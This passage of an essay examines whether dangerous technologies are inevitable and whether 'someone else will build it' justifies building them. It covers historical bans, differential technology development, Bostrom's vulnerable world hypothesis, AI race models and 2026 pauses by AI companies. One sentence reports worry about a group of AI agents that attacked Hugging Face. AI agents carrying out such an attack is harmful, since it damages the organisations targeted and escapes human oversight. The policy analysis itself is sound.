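Bans tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply and secretly, when the incentives to develop it are strong, and when many groups are involved. American officials could inspect a shipment of machinery but could not stop people from copying encryption software over the Internet. Sandberg finds that none of the bans was fully effective.

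He also finds that research and commerce are easier to restrict than the technology itself, because scientists and companies usually obey the law. Drug laws, for example, sharply reduced scientific research on the banned substances, while criminals kept inventing new drugs and new ways to produce them. A government that bans a dangerous technology may likewise stop the most careful developers first.

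Advanced AI meets some conditions on each list. The data centres that train the largest models are expensive and visible, like uranium enrichment plants. But people can copy a finished model as easily as encryption software, the incentives to use it are enormous, and many companies and governments are involved. Sandberg therefore thinks making AI safe is more realistic than giving it up. By his conditions, limiting the largest training projects looks more feasible than banning the use of existing models.

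Other researchers think people underestimate how often restraint succeeds. In *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas described cases in which states or companies held back from technologies that had looked strategically promising, and argued that such cases are easy to overlook because restraint leaves little evidence. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, lists technologies, including human genetic modification, gene drives, geoengineering and nuclear power, that people have pursued slowly or not at all despite apparent incentives.

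Grace's most striking example is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. According to Grace, American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s. The ban delayed research for decades and may well have cost many lives. The need for a vaccine is great, but commercial demand is not strong because most of the victims live in poor countries. Lists of examples like Grace's show that restraint is possible but not how often it works, because nobody has drawn a random sample of technologies. They also cover a few decades at most, which is too short to test the completion conjecture.

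### What eventual arrival leaves open

Someone can accept the completion conjecture and still have a great deal to decide. Suppose that there is a 10 percent chance each year that somebody will develop a certain technology, and that restraint could cut this to 1 percent. The chance that it arrives within n years is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the yearly chance. Without restraint it has an 88 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, and with restraint only 18 percent. Yet over a thousand years its arrival is almost certain either way. A person could truthfully call the technology inevitable in both cases, but most people alive today would live in a very different world.

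The order in which technologies arrive can matter even more. If a weapon will arrive in 10 years and a defence against it in 20, with a 2 percent chance of disaster in each year between them, the total risk is about 18 percent. If people delay the weapon by three years and bring the defence forward by four, the gap shrinks to three years and the risk falls to about 6 percent, even though both technologies still arrive.

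Sandberg imagines a history in which people developed space rockets before they discovered radioactivity. They might then have settled beyond the Earth before they could build nuclear weapons, and a nuclear war would have been less likely to end humanity. The scenario is speculative, and rockets can also deliver nuclear weapons, but it illustrates why an invention's effects depend on what people already have when it arrives.

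### Differential technology development

Differential technology development tries to make use of this, by bringing risk-reducing technologies forward and delaying risk-increasing ones. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, notes that the idea is compatible with plausible forms of determinism. Sandberg describes three kinds of technology worth speeding up:

- Safety technologies change the dangerous technology itself. For example, since the 1960s the United States has fitted nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use.
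- Defensive technologies leave the danger in place but limit the harm, as a vaccine does with a virus.
- Substitutes provide the same benefit with less risk, like the chemicals that replaced CFCs.

The clearest current example is encryption. Powerful quantum computers could break most of the codes that protect bank accounts and state secrets, so cryptographers are developing codes that such computers should not be able to break. They know what the threat is, their solution addresses it directly, and people can start using it before those computers are built.

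Drago offers renewable energy as proof that people can steer technology on a large scale. Governments and investors supported solar panels long before they could compete with coal. The price of a panel fell by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total number shipped. Ten doublings at that rate would cut the price by

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

Early buyers made solar panels cheaper for later ones. The example also shows the limits of steering technology, because this cheap substitute for fossil fuels arrived only after people had burned them for two centuries.

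The main difficulty is knowing which technologies reduce risk. Hiram Maxim, who invented an early machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet officials let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it, and American engineers later used it to design stealth aircraft. Sandberg thinks people can judge more reliably when the danger comes from a defining feature of the technology. Before anybody had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than an ordinary one. These judgements are much harder for general-purpose technologies such as AI.

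Cost is another difficulty. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program probably brought their technologies forward by a decade or more, but each used a noticeable share of a superpower's budget during a contest with an enemy. A safety technology can also fail because people do not want it. The American military resented the locks on nuclear weapons and may have set the codes to all zeros.

It is also easier to speed a technology up than to hold one back. Suppose that 20 laboratories could each release something harmful, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is

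1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

With 100 laboratories, the chance that at least one goes ahead is over 99 percent. Bostrom, Sandberg and Thomas Douglas call this the unilateralist's curse, and it is one reason to believe the completion conjecture. But protective work benefits from the same arithmetic. If 20 funders each have a 90 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good safety project, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will pay for it. The chance is lower if funders all make the same mistake.

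### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Barnett and colleagues treat inevitability as a reason to hurry, while Bostrom draws nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar belief about invention. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they have first left the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade.

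The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the present state of the world. Governments cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime, and no institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People also have very different motives, and a few would destroy civilization even if they would suffer greatly for it.

Bostrom illustrates the vulnerable world hypothesis by imagining a different history of physics. In 1933 Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Suppose he had found that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. If he had kept silent, other physicists would have had the same idea, and warning them would have spread the secret. If the American government had closed its physics departments, scientists in other countries would still have made the discovery.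 If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, there would be about 8,000 such people today.

Simultaneous discovery is alarming in this example because keeping an invention secret is useless if someone else will soon invent it too. Bostrom does not claim that such a technology exists. He considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Weapons that are easy to make are only one kind of vulnerability. A technology might also give an advantage to whichever state attacked first, give millions of people an incentive to do small things that together cause a disaster, or destroy civilization by accident.

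If a dangerous capability is certain to arrive, preparation becomes more valuable. Suppose that preparing costs 5 units and would halve a loss of 100. It is worthwhile if

p × 50 > 5

where p is the probability that the danger arrives while the preparation is still useful. Anyone who puts p above 10 percent should prepare, and someone who considers the danger inevitable has the strongest reason of all. The hypothesis is therefore not fatalistic. Under it the capability may be inevitable, but the disaster depends on whether people have changed their institutions in time.

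Bostrom doubts that people can wait until the danger is obvious before acting. Governments have taken decades to agree on far smaller problems, and somebody might publish instructions for a new weapon within days of the discovery behind it. He also thinks giving up dangerous research would only partly protect people. Stopping all invention would be nearly impossible and would mean permanent stagnation. He does favour giving up some work, such as developing laser enrichment of uranium, because slightly cheaper nuclear power would not justify making bombs easier to build.

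The general remedies Bostrom describes are much more disturbing. Protection against weapons that are easy to make might require constant surveillance of everyone, using cameras and microphones worn around the neck and software to detect suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person, this would cost over $1 trillion a year worldwide. Protection against conflict between states might require an institution strong enough to overrule any of them. Bostrom accepts that a tyrant could use either remedy to keep power forever, and he does not say whether the protection would be worth that danger.

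This is a serious problem for his argument, because a permanent tyranny could itself be an existential catastrophe. The possibility of a technology that nobody has described is a weak reason to build the means of imposing one. Narrower preparations are easier to defend. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not every laboratory would need its own machine, and Sandberg recommends better methods for screening those orders. These measures would make it harder to build a biological weapon, intrude on far fewer people, and be worth having even if the vulnerable world hypothesis were false.

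## The argument that someone else will build it anyway

A developer can admit that the world would be better off without a technology and still justify building it with the no-difference argument that a rival would build it anyway.

1. If this developer does not build the technology, somebody else will.
2. The substitute would build it just as soon and just as safely.
3. The developer's choice does not affect what anyone else decides.
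4. Therefore building it makes the outcome no worse.
5. People may do something that makes the outcome no worse.
6. Therefore the developer may build it.

People who use the argument usually state only premise 1. Simultaneous discovery is fairly good evidence for that premise but has little bearing on premises 2 and 3.

### The weapons scientist

In *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (2003), the Polish translation of his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*, the philosopher Jonathan Glover considers a scientist who can take a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist thinks his country should not do this research but says, truthfully, that somebody else will take the job if he refuses. A hired killer could often say the same. Few people would accept that excuse, but it is hard to say what is wrong with it if consequences are what matter.

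People often reply by asking what would happen if everybody acted this way. Glover, following the philosopher David Lyons, rejects this reply because the answer depends on how people describe the act. A full description would be "taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take". If everybody did that, the same research would take place, so asking the question leads to the conclusion the scientist had already reached. Leaving other people's behaviour out of the description can be dangerous. For example, a country that considered only what would happen if every country disarmed might disarm alone and be destroyed.

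Glover finds side effects more promising to consider. A scientist who refuses the job could do useful research instead, while the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. Refusing on principle may also make weapons research less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against such work without looking like a hypocrite. Someone who takes the job and secretly works slowly has to keep deceiving people, and may find it hard to be honest elsewhere.

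Some side effects grow by repetition, and Glover calls these spirals. If one refusal makes the next more likely, it can have a large effect, although nobody can say in advance how many refusals that takes. But Glover accepts that side effects will not always favour refusing. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other offers might do more good by taking the job.

Others would refuse whatever the consequences. Glover names this attitude after the Russian writer Alexander Solzhenitsyn, who said that a lie might come to rule the world, but not with his help. Glover objects that keeping one's own hands clean may leave other people worse off. In an example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners and offer to free nineteen if a visitor shoots one. A careful engineer who leaves a dangerous project to a careless successor may be in a similar position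 to a visitor who refuses. But if the successor would be equally careful, leaving makes nobody else worse off, and even a slight concern for integrity is a good enough reason to leave.

### Harm that people do together

A related excuse is that one person's contribution is too small to matter. Glover imagines 100 armed bandits who each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they return, and each takes one bean from each of the villagers' 100 bowls. The villagers again lose their lunches, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any one villager. Glover concludes that if 100 such acts together do a noticeable harm, each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of it. He does not extend this to all-or-nothing results such as elections, where an extra vote for a candidate who has already won changes nothing.

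Although extinction either happens or doesn't, a company can raise its probability by a small amount. An increase of a tenth of a percentage point would be too small for anyone to notice, but with about eight billion people alive, it would mean an expected loss of eight million lives.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer could torture one victim by turning a switch a thousand times. Instead, each presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer as much as before, although no torturer makes anyone's pain perceptibly worse. In another case, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made the victim worse off, given what the other did. Parfit concludes that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm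 people, even if it does no harm by itself.

Five companies all building a dangerous technology resemble the two shooters. Each can truthfully say that the other four would be enough to cause the harm, but this does not excuse the five as a group. Parfit's principle fits the weapons scientist less well, because the other applicants do nothing if he takes the job. It also leaves open what a company should do if it accepts that all five should stop but the other four will not.

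### A delay and a change of leader

Suppose that developer A will release a technology in 24 months and developer B in 30. If A withdraws, the technology arrives six months later and B leads. Let a catastrophe cost 1,000 units, so that each percentage point of risk costs 10, and let each month of delay cost 1 unit in lost benefits. The value of A's withdrawal is then

6 × 10 × s − 10 × k − 6

where s is the number of percentage points by which each month of delay cuts the risk, and k is the number that B adds by being less careful than A.

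| | B is as careful as A | B adds 2 points of risk | B adds 4 points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each month of delay cuts the risk by half a point | +24 | +4 | −16 |
| Delay does not cut the risk | −6 | −26 | −46 |

Somebody builds the technology in all six cases, yet A's choice matters in every one. Withdrawal is right if the extra months are useful and B is nearly as careful as A, but wrong if B is much more careless or nobody uses the time. It has no net effect only if B would be just as quick and careful as A, or if the gains and losses cancel.

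A's withdrawal may also change what others do. If it had a 10 percent chance of leading to a joint limit that cut the risk by 10 points, that would add 10 units and turn −6 into +4. But B might hurry once it had a chance to be first. If B finished in 26 months, the best result in the table would fall from +24 to +8.

Unlike withdrawing, pausing for three months keeps A in first place if B does not speed up. If each month of the pause cuts the risk by half a point, the pause gains 12 units however careless B is, even where withdrawing would lose 16. Pausing for longer than six months would give B the lead. A company that is ahead can therefore often reduce the risk without letting a competitor build the technology first, although it may not know exactly how far ahead it is.

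Developers often say that if they stop, someone less careful will take over. This differs from the argument that stopping would change nothing, because it implies that their choice makes a difference. It can be a good reason to build, but the developer then has to show that it is safer than other developers and that its work does not speed them up.

### How a race changes everyone's behaviour

Developers may become less careful because they are competing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The winner is the team with the highest score:

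score = capability − safety

If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the others. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A higher μ means that skill matters more relative to cutting corners.

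The researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. If the teams know nobody's capability, including their own, each chooses a safety level of

μ/(e × n)

where n is the number of teams, or full safety if this exceeds 1. With μ equal to 2 and e equal to 1, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
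|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

A team that cuts corners may spoil a victory it would have had anyway. When more teams compete, each is less likely to win without cutting corners, so each has less to lose by cutting them. Information about the teams' capabilities adds to the danger, because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close will cut precautions to stay ahead.

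If one of three teams in the table withdraws, somebody still builds the AI, but the risk falls in every column. Premise 3 of the no-difference argument is false in this model because each team's presence changes how the others behave.

Adding teams does not always make the race more dangerous. If μ is 10 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3 to 0.5 percent. Only weak teams gamble in this case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

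These results depend on the strong assumptions that the first success ends the race, that lower safety always brings a team closer to winning, and that the teams cannot make agreements. Lowering enmity from 1 to 0.5 would cut the risk with five teams that have no information from 60 to 20 percent, so Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects. Their model does not represent calendar time, so it cannot be used to estimate the value of a delay.

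Li Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds the calendar by putting several companies into his earlier model of an 18-month period of rapid AI progress. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Going faster improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe would destroy every company's stake, and each counts only the loss of its own. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if this cuts the total danger by at least

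N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of companies, r the monthly discount rate, κ the advantage that a month's head start gives, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies this comes to 8.3 percent. Under a common rule somebody wins the prize at any speed, so the required cut is only r, or 0.25 percent.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
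|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on the delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

If one of the three companies slowed to the pace of the unlimited common rule and the others did not react, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 61 percent by Gan's formulas. He finds that the others would also slow down part of the way, but that one company's restraint would still achieve much less than a rule for all three. Even so, cutting the risk by 14 percentage points would be an enormous benefit.

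As in Gan's earlier model, the 75 percent figure is a forecasting group's judgment. He also set the strength of competition so that racing companies would spend half their computing power on capability. The model therefore cannot show that competition is why companies move fast. The common rule counts only the companies' interests. At Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day, about 260 million people would die during the 51 extra months, and earlier AI might have saved some of them.

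In Gan's model, if every company published its discoveries immediately, nobody could get ahead and the race would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is compatible with the finding that information is dangerous, because Armstrong and colleagues let teams learn how strong their rivals are, whereas Gan lets them use their rivals' discoveries. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some research private, and publication also helps foreign competitors.

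### Pauses and promises in 2026

In February 2026, *Semafor* reported that Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In the worked example this makes some sense, because a pause by a company with no lead mainly changes who is first. But if several companies are level and all adopt this policy, none of them will pause.

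In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called for slower AI progress. He worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a group of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He linked his goal to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees of AI companies. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. By 2026, he expected that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

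Amodei proposed three steps:

- each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed
- democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. That is some evidence that one company's position can influence others, although an endorsement requires little of a company. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists the obstacles as competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and opposition from President Trump, whose government did not want to lose its edge over China.

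*Axios* reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September the company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and the *Wall Street Journal* reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. OpenAI's 30 November statement, *People must remain in control of the future*, said the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". That may well be true, but a pause that loses customers to a rival still delays the most dangerous systems if the rival's model is weaker or arrives later.

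Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of AI depend heavily on who builds it and how. That is inconsistent with claiming that it makes no difference who builds it, so his case for building it has to be that Anthropic's participation makes the outcome better.

Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his estimate that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Anthropic was two months ahead, it could wait six weeks without losing its lead. If it was level with its rivals, the delay would mostly have changed who came first. *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller research projects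 continued, so the real delay was somewhat shorter than six weeks.

### A pause by one company and a limit on all

A company can end its own pause whenever it likes. An enforceable joint limit has to cover every company that could take the lead, let outsiders check compliance, and carry serious penalties for violations. None of the measures that companies adopted in 2026 did all of this.

| Measure | Who has to comply | Limit on speed | Who checks |
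|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI | A temporary stop for its most capable models | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's delay | Anthropic | At least six weeks | Anthropic |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Six companies, voluntarily | None | Auditors whom the companies hire |
| The law that Amodei proposes | Every leading American developer | A wait of 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next | Government agencies or licensed organisations |

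The companies signed the accord on 29 September. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that they later accepted deadlines, including an outside auditor by the end of December and minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027. Gan points out that the accord has no penalties and lets each company go as fast as it likes. In his model, even requiring every company to devote 25 percent of its computing power to safety, instead of 5 percent, would lower the risk only from 75 to 54 percent, because companies would respond by racing harder.

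OpenAI also asked for shared standards, so that careful companies would not fall behind. It began publishing its progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and suggested basing common limits on it. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, revealing progress could make close rivals take more risks. But a joint limit needs a measure that everyone can check, so some of that risk may be worth accepting.

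An American law would still leave other countries free to continue. American companies would then be in the position of developer A, with Chinese companies as developer B, 6 to 12 months behind. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) thinks this lead is far too short because making superintelligence safe will take many years. He wants the United States to pause immediately and negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail, he wants it to resume as slowly as it can without losing to China. Amodei considers a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Both accept that China is a real competitor. Their dispute depends on how long safety research will take and whether China would agree to a limit.

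### Self-fulfilling and self-serving claims

Suppose three companies would each prefer that nobody built a technology, but each builds it because it expects the other two to. All three predictions come true, but only because the companies believed them, and a credible agreement not to build could have made them false.

The blogger thezvi makes a similar charge against Anthropic in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that its race towards superintelligence leads others to race too. Amodei hopes for the opposite influence, a "race to the top" in which competitors copy good practices. He says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Both effects are plausible and may happen together. If either is real, a company's choice affects its rivals.

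The argument is also convenient for people who will profit from building. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, notes that Anthropic announced a six-week delay eleven days after its shares began trading. Nobody outside the company could check the original date, and Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough. Anthropic also kept releasing products during the delay. The post accepts that something was probably delayed, because Anthropic had already told investors so in a prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risks.

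Anthropic and OpenAI would gain from a belief that their rivals cannot be stopped, but that does not make the belief false. If either company closed, its rivals would go on building AI. But this supports only premise 1 of the no-difference argument. It does not show that the rivals would build the same systems on the same date, with the same care and without reacting to the closure.

One test of a company's sincerity is what it would accept if its rivals were bound too. A company that builds only because others do should support a limit on everyone, let outsiders inspect its work, and name in advance the evidence that would make it stop. Amodei has asked for a law and for outside evaluators, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. But he leaves that judgment to Anthropic, and his proposed wait of at most 90 days is short compared with the years Lifland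 expects the safety work to take.
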